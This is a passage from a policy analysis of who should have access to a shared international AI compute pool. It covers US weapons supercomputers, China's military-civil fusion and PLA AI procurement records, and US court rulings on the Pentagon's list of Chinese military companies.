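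The United States does the same kind of weapons work that it suspects the Chinese centres of doing. In January 2025, officials dedicated El Capitan, a $600 million supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, to nuclear stockpile work and other national security missions, according to Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025). In its annual report, LLNL (2026) describes using the machine to model weapons in high detail.

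In its notices, the United States objects to activities that run against American interests, without claiming that simulating warheads is wrong in itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both China and the United States as nuclear-weapon states, so neither breaks the treaty merely by running such simulations. The United States is applying a double standard, but that is normal for a government that arms itself and tries to slow down a rival. If both countries belonged to a shared compute pool, each would have good reason to apply the same standard to the other's laboratories.

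### Separate machines in the United States

The US Energy Department uses separate supercomputers for open science and nuclear weapons work. The Exascale Computing Project's *Foundations to National Progress* (2024) lists Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora in Illinois under the department's Office of Science. El Capitan does classified computing and belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for warheads. A Livermore official told AFCEA, a defence technology association, that three weapons laboratories share El Capitan.

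Livermore also planned a smaller companion to El Capitan, Tuolumne, for unclassified research. Tom's Hardware's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance* puts it at 10 to 15 percent of El Capitan's performance. If price rose in line with speed, it would cost $60 million to $90 million. An LLNL bulletin describes a zone within the laboratory's unclassified systems where users need special approval and must log in through an extra gateway.

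Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, is buying two large machines, Mission and Vision, from the same manufacturer. Both will use the same type of Nvidia chips. Mission will run only classified work, and Vision will be available for unclassified work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) expects the two to have similar AI capabilities.

The laboratory's previous AI machine, Venado, shows that open users can lose access when there is only one machine. In its first year, researchers used it to study materials, disease treatments and the electricity grid. In 2025 it moved to a classified network, where its uses include studying how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Mark Chadwick, a senior official there, explains in the laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) that the move was always planned but happened quickly because AI was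 advancing so fast. Vision is due in 2027 at the earliest, so open projects that depended on Venado face a gap of about two years unless other machines have room for them.

Separating classified work from open work protects secrets and lets a university bring in foreign colleagues and publish without a security review of every job. It also makes it hard for urgent weapons work to displace climate modelling jobs on Frontier.

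The American arrangement separates secret work from open work, but some open work has military value. Vision's projects will include unclassified national security research alongside biomedicine and energy. A navy might run an ocean forecast on such a machine if nothing in it was secret. A pool that copied this arrangement would still need to screen projects by purpose if it wanted its open machine to be civilian.

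### Whether the Genesis Mission blurs the line

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The White House order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Energy Department to integrate its resources into the American Science and Security Platform, a "secure, unified platform" that provides supercomputers, datasets and AI models. The order lists national security sites among the participants.

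The order keeps the classification rules in force, requires strict vetting of users, and does not merge the machines. NNSA has since added to the separation by opening a cloud service for secret nuclear weapons data in June 2026, built with Amazon.

The programme is much more mixed. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) covers nearly 300 projects in energy, basic science and national security. NNSA (2026) credits the Genesis Mission with Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that its engineers designed with AI and supercomputers. The agency's head has also presented Mission and Vision as a response to the Genesis Mission's call for partnerships with industry (NNSA, 2026).

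Models could make it even harder to separate civilian from military use. The platform is supposed to offer foundation models, which are large models built for general use within a particular science. A weapons designer could run a copy of a materials model trained on Frontier. A foreign government applying the loose wording of the 2021 notice could then argue that Frontier supports American military modernisation.

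### Protecting a pool's chip supply

Suppose a pool has 100,000 chips, replaces a fifth of them every year and gives 5 percent of its computing time to weapons work. Because of that work, the country that makes the chips refuses further export licences. After two years, 40,000 chips are overdue for replacement, and civilian users would have had 95 percent of the computing time on the new ones. The pool could expel the weapons users, but the country might still take years to resume licensing.

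Whether a supplier objects to weapons work will depend on whose weapons they are. American companies sell chips for El Capitan with their government's full support. A pool serving only allies of the chip-making countries could probably admit defence work, as Europe has begun to do, without much danger to its chip supply. In a global pool, almost any army would be a rival of some government with influence over chips or chipmaking tools.

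A separate machine for defence users would reduce the risk, but only if it had its own legal owner and purchasing office. Preferably, it would also be at another site. The Entity List identifies organisations by name, alias and address, so if one operator ran a civilian hall and a military hall under one name, a listing would cut off both.

Separate civilian and military machines cost more than a shared one. If civilian demand peaks at 80 units of computing and military demand at 30, but their combined demand never exceeds 90, a shared machine needs 90 units, while separate machines need 110, or 22 percent more hardware. Extra buildings and staff add to the cost. Under a global compute cap, the additional chips would also use up part of the allowance. Excluding weapons work altogether would be cheaper for the pool, although armies would still benefit from any chips the pool freed at home.

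None of this would fully protect a pool from a supplier that acts on suspicion, because the American standard covers organisations that merely pose a risk of future military involvement. The founding treaty could require a member to take its evidence to the pool's inspectors before restricting exports. The United States would then give up a power that one committee can now use by majority vote, and would probably demand access to the usage logs in return.

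## Military-civil fusion in China: which firms and universities serve the military

American suspicion of Chinese computing centres rests partly on military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining its civilian and defence economies. Public contract records show that the Chinese military buys AI from more than a thousand firms, universities and institutes, mostly in small amounts, and that many of these suppliers also do ordinary civilian work. The records do not show that the policy has succeeded so fully that the operator of a pooled facility could reasonably treat every Chinese applicant as a military user.

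### From Deng Xiaoping's factories to a national strategy

China's military-civil fusion policy began as a way to help the civilian economy. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, trace it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007. Xi Jinping then made it a national strategy overseen by a central commission, and wanted civilian technology to strengthen the military too.

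The Communist Party wrote military-civil fusion into its constitution in October 2017, as the last item in a list of seven that also includes rural revitalisation and sustainable development. In his report to the same party congress, Xi said that China would "build integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a Center for a New American Security paper by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, quotes both texts.

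The US government has sometimes used "military-civil fusion" to mean China's acquisition of foreign technology. In May 2020 the Trump administration ordered officials to deny or cancel visas for Chinese students and researchers from universities involved in the strategy, which it defined as actions "to acquire and divert foreign technologies". Kania and Laskai object that this describes technology transfer in general. The Chinese policy mainly aims to get China's own companies and laboratories to work with its army.

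China has promoted military-civil fusion mostly with money and easier access to contracts. Between 2015 and early 2021 it set up more than 35 investment funds for companies involved in fusion, with a planned total of about $68.5 billion. Kania and Laskai doubt that the funds had all that money. Some did not spend what they had raised, and some may have claimed more than they had. The military also opened public procurement platforms where companies outside the traditional arms industry could find and bid for tenders. The defence industry's regulator signed "joint construction" agreements with universities. The search company Baidu reportedly set up a laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, to work on AI for command and control.

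Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" much less in public. McFaul and colleagues consider the reasons unclear. QOSHE's *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, written after China issued the outline of its new Five-Year Plan in March 2026, argues that Beijing kept the strategy but dropped the phrase because it had become an irritant in relations with the United States. Tai Ming Cheung's *Back to the Future* (2025) says that "National Strategic Integration" now guides the work, and describes this approach as opaque and still in its infancy. The newer label closely resembles Xi's wording of 2017, which suggests that the vocabulary has changed more than the policy. An access rule that referred to "military-civil fusion enterprises" would already be out of date, because a company could truthfully say that it belonged to no such programme.

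### The contract study of 2023 and 2024

The best public evidence on who serves the Chinese military is a 2025 study by McFaul and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. They collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the military published between January 2023 and December 2024. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), examined nearly 350 contracts from 2020.

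The team searched for the notices using Chinese keywords and used a language model to classify whether each purchase involved AI. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. The definition is broad, covering drones, virtual-reality trainers and data labelling as well as language models, but excluding medical systems.

The notices named 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked up the 338 suppliers that won two or more and sorted them by the ownership they disclosed. The counts for state-owned enterprises below follow from the study's other figures.

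| Group | Suppliers | Contracts | Known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Firms that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Firms that report no state ownership made up 72 percent of these suppliers and won almost half of the contracts, but received only about a quarter of the known contract value. State-owned enterprises received 63 percent. Two-thirds of the firms in the last row were founded after 2010. Whether private companies or the old arms makers appear to dominate military AI in China depends on whether one counts contracts or money.

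The researchers did not classify the remaining 1,222 winners, which received one contract each. Most are probably small private firms, but the study does not show this.

The ownership categories may understate ties to the state, because McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies wrote about themselves. They expect that many of the firms in the last row have indirect or hidden state ties. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, the most of any firm in that row. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which the United States placed under export restrictions in 2019. In 2021, iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the subsidiary to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives, so an operator that checked only the share register would find two separate companies.

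### What the notices leave out

The study covers only what the military chose to publish, so it omits secret contracts. It also lacks a batch of notices from early 2023. The contracts with a known value total $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. The study therefore can't show how much the military spends on AI or who does the most sensitive work.

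A small public contract may also lead to larger secret ones. McFaul and colleagues explain that a firm that does well on an open tender can gain access to invitation-only contracts, which often have better profit margins. Subcontractors would not normally appear in public notices either. If a drone maker wins a tender and buys its vision software from a start-up, the start-up is a military supplier in practice, but only the drone maker appears in the notice.

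Software that the military gets for free leaves even less of a trace. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, October 2025) describes dozens of military procurement documents for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Private firms won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware company that is licensed for classified work and builds its machines around Huawei chips. Reuters, in a story republished by BusinessWorld, found a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's model Qwen, but could not verify all of the tenders that Cheung and Lau had seen.

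DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a contractor can download a model and adapt it without telling the company. The tenders are therefore good evidence that the military uses DeepSeek's work, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek serves the military. A test that screens applicants by their customers might admit the company.

### Newer evidence from 2026

Research published in 2026 has examined what the military asks for as well as who wins its contracts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, concentrating on command, surveillance and targeting. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, drones from DJI and robot dogs from Unitree. One unit wanted a DeepSeek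 system that could translate, extract key information and analyse flight paths. Another wanted a training ground for cyber operations that could use such models for "intelligent attack".

One of their examples is a request for hardware. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow exporters to send to China without a licence. The laboratory wanted to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with the help of Chinese language models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to sixteen such chips outside a monitored facility. Under a cap of that kind, the laboratory could have kept its chips and would not have needed to apply to a shared pool.

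In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for WireScreen, a company that sells business data, and traced a network of 374 companies. The military buyers increasingly relied on intermediaries, shell firms and companies that rent out computing. Suppliers often hid American chips inside servers described as Chinese.

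In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI developer in Beijing. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), what they discussed has not been disclosed. The visits are a reason to ask questions, but they do not establish that Zhipu had a contract with the military. The committees also described military interest in using AI for medical records and clinical decisions, which most people would consider civilian work in a city hospital.

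### The argument from legal compulsion

Some American officials and researchers see no point in identifying which Chinese firms and universities serve the military, because they think the Chinese state can make any company help. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said in 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, or FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, wrote that fusion "will ensure the rapid weaponization of any private-sector innovation". American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that any export of advanced AI chips to China amounts to support for the Chinese military because AI is dual-use.

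The legal part of the argument has some basis, since a prosecutor who wanted to force a company to hand over a model could probably find a clause to cite. Article 11 of China's National Security Law of 2015 requires citizens, companies and other organisations to safeguard national security. Article 9 of the National Defence Law of 1997 provides for legal action against anyone who refuses to perform national defence obligations. The intelligence and cybersecurity laws impose similarly vague duties.

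Kania and Laskai reply that none of these laws creates a general duty to take part in fusion. The investor Peter Thiel claimed that an amendment to China's constitution required all research to be shared with the army, but he seems to have confused the national constitution with the Communist Party's, which binds only party members. Legislators had been considering a law to promote fusion since 2012, and a draft introduced in 2018 had made little progress by 2020. Chinese experts complained that the lack of a clear legal basis was holding the policy back, which suggests that existing law did not already oblige every company to take part.

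Kania and Laskai concede that the state doesn't really need a law to pressure a company, and that a Chinese company has much less chance of fighting back in court or in the press than an American one. But they doubt that such pressure works as a routine method. When a regulator demanded user data from the ride-hailing company Didi, Didi hesitated and then supplied the data on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme. Complex weapons also require thousands of suppliers to cooperate for years, and it is hard to get that cooperation through threats.

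In their account, fusion was still mostly an aspiration in 2021. They cite Chinese estimates that only 2 percent of private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, up from less than 1 percent in 2010, and mainly in auxiliary roles. Companies with foreign investors could not get the necessary licences. Many others found the paperwork too slow and civilian customers more profitable.

The 2025 contract study supports them on how firms come to work for the military. Thousands of organisations bid for AI contracts. Firms that report no state ownership won 61 percent of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, nearly the same rate as state-owned enterprises, although the notices name only the three strongest bidders. The winners could expect follow-on orders, subsidies and a better reputation. The state would not need to hold a competition for a $170,000 contract if it routinely took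 what it wanted from firms.

The same data make the "patchy" view look somewhat dated. In 2021 Kania and Laskai described the military as still cut off from much of the commercial technology sector. Two years later, 243 firms with no declared state owner were winning repeat AI contracts. The trend had already begun to concern Kania, who told a US congressional commission in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023) that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and surpass the United States. The policy has become more effective, though fusion remains far from complete.

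Award notices and similar records cannot settle whether China can compel companies to serve the military. If officials ordered a company to hand over a model, they would not publish an award notice. The claim also concerns what China could do in a crisis, and a decade of voluntary contracts is weak evidence of that.

However, the argument is too broad to support an access rule, because the duty in Article 11 applies to a children's hospital in Chengdu as well as to a drone maker. An operator that took it seriously would have to exclude the whole country, as CERN did with Russia's institutes, and should then openly adopt a nationality rule instead of examining each applicant's ties. Other governments can compel companies too. The US Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require them to put defence orders first. Chinese companies do have fewer ways to resist, but a treaty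 that China was expected to sign could hardly be based on that difference.

The possibility that Chinese officials could compel a company to hand over model weights is a better argument for keeping the weights inside the facility. A company can't surrender weights it doesn't have, so officials would have to pressure the operator instead.

### The Seven Sons and the universities that are not on the list

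The "Seven Sons of National Defence" are public universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry. They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. All seven won AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, 114 in total.

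These universities answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a civilian ministry, so a rule that excluded only organisations owned by the armed forces would let them in. Their contracts and teaching reveal much more about their military ties than their ownership does. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to develop a model for swarms of underwater drones, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology teaches courses on intelligent rocket systems and target recognition. These universities also spend heavily on defence research, and it would be hard to call military work a small sideline at any of them.

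Each of the seven is nevertheless a large university with many departments. Northwestern Polytechnical University won 33 contracts, but its national research centre for drones did not appear in any of the notices. A university's contract total therefore does not show which of its laboratories do the military work. A biologist at one of the seven who applied for compute to model protein structures might have no contact with the weapons departments. Beihang physicists already work on a CERN experiment whose results are public.

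A blacklist of seven names would also miss most of the universities that supply the military. The contract study found 51 universities with at least two AI-related contracts. McFaul and colleagues checked them against a tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which rates Chinese universities by how risky their defence ties are. ASPI rated 29 of the 51 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and the other eight were not in the tracker.

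| University | One of the Seven Sons | ASPI risk rating | AI-related contracts, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical | Yes | Very high | 33 |
| Harbin Engineering | Yes | Very high | 10 |
| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Yes | Very high | 9 |
| Tsinghua | No | Very high | 7 |
| Beijing Jiao Tong | No | Medium | 7 |
| East China Normal | No | Low | 5 |
| Nankai | No | Low | 3 |
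| Beijing University of Technology | No | Not rated | 3 |

Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which answers to civilian authorities, won 15 contracts, while two of the Seven Sons in the table won fewer. One of the 15 was for research on controlling neural networks that make decisions. Tsinghua's contracts included one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which has a low risk rating, won a contract for software that helps unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings and could probably also guide a delivery robot.

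According to Kania and Laskai, several hundred Chinese universities receive military funding, teach military students, do defence research or host laboratories for it. An operator that excluded all of them would lose many of China's best AI researchers. American universities have had to decide one partner at a time whether to keep such ties. After a House committee report in September 2024, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended its partnership with Tsinghua.

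Screening Chinese universities by laboratory and project would make more sense. The operator could ask the lead researcher to list the group's military funding, and check the answer against published contracts and papers. A group that did both military and civilian work would still be a problem, because its members could use what they learned on the shared machine in their military projects. The same problem arises with the American weapons laboratories whose physicists have worked at CERN.

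### CETC, AVIC and their civilian companies

China's defence conglomerates have civilian businesses partly because Deng told them to start some. CETC has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, and its products range from military radars to power plant equipment. It won 90 AI-related contracts in the two years, the most of any state-owned enterprise. The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which designs fighter jets, won at least 26.

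The ownership of these subsidiaries is usually clear, and a strict ownership test would exclude them all. A CETC company that applied for compute to schedule freight trains would fail because a sister institute builds command systems. Such a rule is easy to apply and hard to evade without selling the subsidiary, but it would also exclude a great deal of harmless work.

The contracts suggest that these state-owned groups' military AI work is concentrated in their research institutes and laboratories, which won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million. That is about 30 percent of the contracts won by state-owned enterprises but 55 percent of their value. CETC's institute in Nanjing won a $5.1 million contract for a big-data system. CETC's 54th Research Institute, which is already on the US Entity List, won seven contracts, including one for a drone control simulator. An operator could start by excluding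 the institutes and examining the commercial subsidiaries separately.

McFaul and colleagues added each subsidiary's contracts to its parent's total to avoid undercounting the big groups. This was sensible for a study of who supplies the military, but it means the 90 contracts cannot show how many of CETC's hundreds of subsidiaries did no military AI work. Finding that out would require more than contract notices.

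Shared staff and funding would matter more than which company signs the contract. If the freight company's engineers spend half the year at the radar institute, its training runs on the shared machine will improve the institute's skills. If the parent company pays for the freight company's computing, access to the shared machine also frees money for weapons. An operator could require separate staff, separate accounts and a ban on transferring models within the group. It would have to check compliance inside China, and the Chinese government might well refuse to let foreign inspectors see the payroll of a company that shares an owner with a missile maker.

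### Private firms with a few military customers

Private firms are the most numerous suppliers and vary the most. JOUAV, a drone company in Sichuan that has sold products in 40 countries, won 12 AI-related contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment. PIESAT sells combat simulations and automatic target recognition as well as satellite data services. Sichuan Tengden, which won six contracts and sold the military's Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, reports no state ownership but has ties to the state. Two regional governments have invested heavily in it, and its founder was previously a deputy director of an AVIC design institute, where he helped design fighter jets.

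A limit on the share of revenue from military sales, meant to separate arms makers from firms with one army customer, would mainly exclude small firms, since most of the private suppliers in the contract study are small. Large companies could do far more military work and still pass. Under a 5 percent limit, a company with sales of $50 million and one average contract of $170,000 would be at 0.3 percent and could use the pool. A start-up with sales of $400,000 and the same contract would be at 43 percent and could not, even if both had sold the army the same translation software.

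A monetary limit on military sales would treat the two firms alike, but a company could split a large order between affiliates, and secret contracts would not be counted. The operator could combine a generous limit with a rule on permitted uses, so that a firm with a few military customers could use the shared machine only for its civilian products. Firms with larger defence businesses would need closer inspection or a separate machine.

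This would still leave out the companies that sell computing. In July 2024 a military unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, with access to Nvidia V100 or A100 chips, according to McFaul and Bresnick. A core hour is one processor core running for one hour, so the request equaled about 1,140 cores running for a year. The unit didn't need to own the machine or deal with its owner, because a small cloud company with no earlier military sales could have bought the hours from a shared facility and resold them. To guard against this, the facility's contracts would have to ban the resale of access time, and its staff would have to compare the jobs that ran with the projects that users had described.

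## Xiaomi, Hesai and DJI: how American courts tested claims of military ties

Contract records show who has sold to the Chinese military, but an access rule also needs a definition of a military tie. The United States has two definitions that the operator of a shared facility might copy. The Defense Department publishes a list of "Chinese military companies", and the Commerce Department requires exporters to find out whether a foreign customer is a "military end user". Since 2021 several Chinese companies have sued to get off the Defense Department's list, giving judges a rare chance to examine the evidence behind it. Some of that evidence was wrong, and the courts accepted other evidence that was fairly weak.

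### The Pentagon's list and the exporters' rule

Section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021 requires the secretary of defense to publish a yearly list of Chinese military companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. A company can qualify if certain Chinese bodies own or control it, if it acts for them, or if it is "affiliated with" them. These bodies include the armed forces, the police, the intelligence service, the industry ministry and SASAC, the commission that holds the central government's shares in state-owned companies.

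A company can also qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base" if, for example, it has knowingly accepted state help through science programmes linked to military planning, has its offices in a military-civil fusion zone, or holds a licence for military production. Congress widened the law in December 2024 by adding the words "affiliated with", defined as "in close formal or informal association", and by counting an industrial award called "Single Champion" as state help.

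Being on the list bars a company from Defense Department and Department of Homeland Security contracts and from some Energy Department money. It also frightens customers, but it does not stop anyone from selling chips to the company.

Since 2020, the military end user rule, section 744.21 of the export regulations, has required exporters to get a licence to send certain goods to China if they know the buyer is a military end user. The term covers the armed services, the national police, intelligence organisations, and anyone whose work is meant to support military end uses, which roughly means making, running or maintaining weapons and other military equipment. The Commerce Department lists some of these users, but exporters must watch for the rest themselves, using the rule's description.

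Under the exporters' rule, a navy, an intelligence service or a national police force that applied for shared compute would be a military end user. A firm that sells accounting software to a barracks probably would not be, because the software does not help anyone build or run a weapon. The same firm could still be put on the Pentagon's list because of an industrial award. The exporters' rule is the more sensible test for a shared facility, though it depends on what the seller manages to find out.

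### Subsidiaries, and a rule on hold

In September 2025 the Commerce Department tried to stop listed organisations from buying through their subsidiaries. Its affiliates rule would automatically extend export restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together own at least half. If a listed missile maker owned 30 percent of a train manufacturer and a listed radar maker owned 20 percent, the train manufacturer would need the same licences as its owners, even if it had never sold anything to an army.

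The rule applied for only a few weeks before the department suspended it for a year in November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. In December 2026, the rule therefore has no effect, and a subsidiary faces these restrictions only if officials have listed it by name or it falls under another control. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the trade truce between the United States and China. Members of a pool could bargain over a rule on subsidiaries in the same way, so the rule would be safer in the founding treaty than in the operator's regulations.

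A half-ownership rule is easy to apply if the share register is accurate, but it would not have covered iFlytek Digital after the company's reported sale to insiders.

### Xiaomi's award and its plans for 5G

The Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi under an older law, from 1998, in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration. The listing would have forced American investors to sell their shares in the company. The Pentagon's main evidence was that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had received a state award for "outstanding builders of socialism with Chinese characteristics", and that the company was investing heavily in 5G and artificial intelligence, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern warfare.

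Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing that March. The older law also used the word "affiliated", which he read as requiring that another party effectively control the company or that the two share an owner. Neither Lei's award nor Xiaomi's work on 5G and AI came close to showing that. Hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award, including some who sold infant formula, and 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. The Pentagon dropped the listing in May instead of continuing to defend it, and Xiaomi is not on the 2026 list.

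The second half of his reasoning matters most for shared compute. Everyone who applies to an AI facility works on AI, so treating AI work as a sign of military ties would exclude every applicant.

The first half is less relevant now, because Congress's 2024 definition is much looser than the judge's. Two organisations can be in "close informal association" without either controlling the other. A company that has itself received an award could now have a harder time in court than Xiaomi did, as DJI discovered.

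### Hesai and DJI lose in 2025

Hesai makes lidar, sensors that measure distance with light, mainly for driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024, and Hesai sued in May. That August the Financial Times reported that government lawyers had concluded they could not win the case, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*. In October the Pentagon removed Hesai from the list and immediately relisted it, citing new evidence and additional reasons.

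Judge Paul Friedman upheld Hesai's new listing in July 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports that he read the phrase "military-civil fusion contributor" as setting two requirements. A company must fit one of the categories in the law, such as accepting state help, and it must also contribute to China's defence industry. He found enough evidence that Hesai did. EVMagz, a trade site, reports that he relied on lidar's military uses and on Hesai's cooperation with Chinese agencies.

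DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, lost its case before the same judge that September. Friedman accepted that a Chinese state body had recognised DJI as a national technology centre, a status that brought subsidies. He also found that its drones had "substantial theoretical and actual military application", according to ChannelNews' *DJI Loses US Court Battle Over Pentagon Blacklist*. He considered DJI's ban on military use of its products irrelevant.

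The judge did reject parts of the Pentagon's case. He was not persuaded that Chinese ministries controlled DJI, and the law firm White & Case notes that the Pentagon failed to prove that the Communist Party indirectly owned the company. In his view, ownership required some degree of control, so holding a few shares was not enough.

His treatment of DJI's own ban would be a problem for any operator that relies on users' promises. If a product's possible uses decide the matter, neither a drone maker nor a university that wants to train a vision model can clear itself by promising to do only civilian work. That standard may be reasonable for a government choosing its suppliers, but a shared facility that adopted it would have very few users left.

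### The appeals of August 2026

Both companies appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington decided the cases four days apart, with Judge Garcia writing both opinions. *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) upheld the finding that DJI had received state help. The opinion shows how little evidence a court may require. The Pentagon had relied on a news article reporting that DJI was one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers and that such centers enjoy cash subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that eligibility for a benefit is different from receiving it, and its lawyers said it had never received any help through the designation. The court thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer from the article that it had.

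The court described its review as "highly deferential". It will uphold a finding if a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate, even if the judges would have decided differently. DJI also argued that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell were technology centres with militarily useful products, and that the Pentagon had not listed them. The court replied that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company in the world before listing one.

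DJI won on a different point, Garcia's holding that a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the agency's own reasons. The Pentagon's report had a section on how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but everything except the heading was blacked out in the public version. Friedman had relied instead on the government lawyers' arguments and on facts from elsewhere in the report. Garcia sent the question back to Friedman, who may now read the secret version. Friedman's finding about the drones' military applications therefore no longer supports the listing.

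Hesai won more than DJI did. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the court ruled that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. The Constitution requires this because a listed company automatically loses the right to compete for certain government contracts. DJI had also complained about the lack of notice, but it had argued only that the listing shut it out of its trade, which was hard to show for a company with about 90 percent of the world's consumer drone market.

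The government had warned that advance notice would let companies hide their ties by creating new firms or concealing their owners. That worry is fair and would apply to applicants for shared compute, but the court saw no sign that it applied to Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew the Pentagon was watching it. The judges did not decide whether the evidence against Hesai was good enough, and they left the listing in place while the Pentagon repeats the process. Hesai and DJI both remain on the list.

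### The 2026 list and WuXi's 5.32 percent

The Pentagon posted a new 1260H list on 13 February 2026 and had it taken down about an hour later. The version that replaced it, published on 8 June, has 188 names, up from 134 the year before, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*. The additions include Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) counted ten removals. In July a judge ordered a reprieve for Alibaba (Dent 2026, *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*).

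The Pentagon also added WuXi AppTec, which does laboratory work for drug companies, to its list, and that case went worst for the department. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the listing to a scarlet letter and blocked it on 7 August. The department had claimed that AVIC, the state-owned maker of fighter jets, held 5.32 percent of WuXi through an investment fund. Its own sources showed instead that the fund had put 5.32 percent of its money into WuXi shares. WuXi calculated that this holding was worth about $200,000, or 0.001 percent of the company. A 5.32 percent stake in WuXi would have cost roughly $850 million, more than 40 times the fund's total assets.

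The rest of the evidence was a table of approved medical studies. The Pentagon described five sets of them as partnerships between WuXi and universities supervised by China's defence science agency, and another as a joint study with a military hospital. But the table listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The Danish company Novo Nordisk had applied to run the study at the military hospital. The University of Michigan had applied to run one at a hospital tied to Peking University, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia pointed out that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company too. Quoting the Xiaomi ruling, Judge Boasberg wrote that such errors "do not inspire confidence in the fastidiousness of the agency's decision-making process".

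Within ten days of the listing, WuXi's customers had begun asking about it, and several then paused or cancelled work, although no law required them to. The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list in November but reserved the right to relist the company on other grounds, according to the notice quoted in Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026).

A shared computing facility is in much the same position as WuXi's laboratories, because it processes other people's work to order. If running samples for a university hospital counts as an affiliation with the defence industry, so does running the hospital's model. The facility could then be labelled military because of a customer's customer, which would be dangerous if it depends on imported chips.

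### How many firms each criterion would catch

The law now requires a published reason for every listing. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives reasons, most a sentence or two long, for 80 companies and groups. The other names on the list are subsidiaries. Counting the reasons shows what the Pentagon relies on, at least in public.

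| Criterion | Entries that cite it, out of 80 | Ordinary firms it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership or control by SASAC | 46 | The central state-owned groups and all their subsidiaries |
| "Little Giant" or "Single Champion" award | 19 | More than 14,000 |
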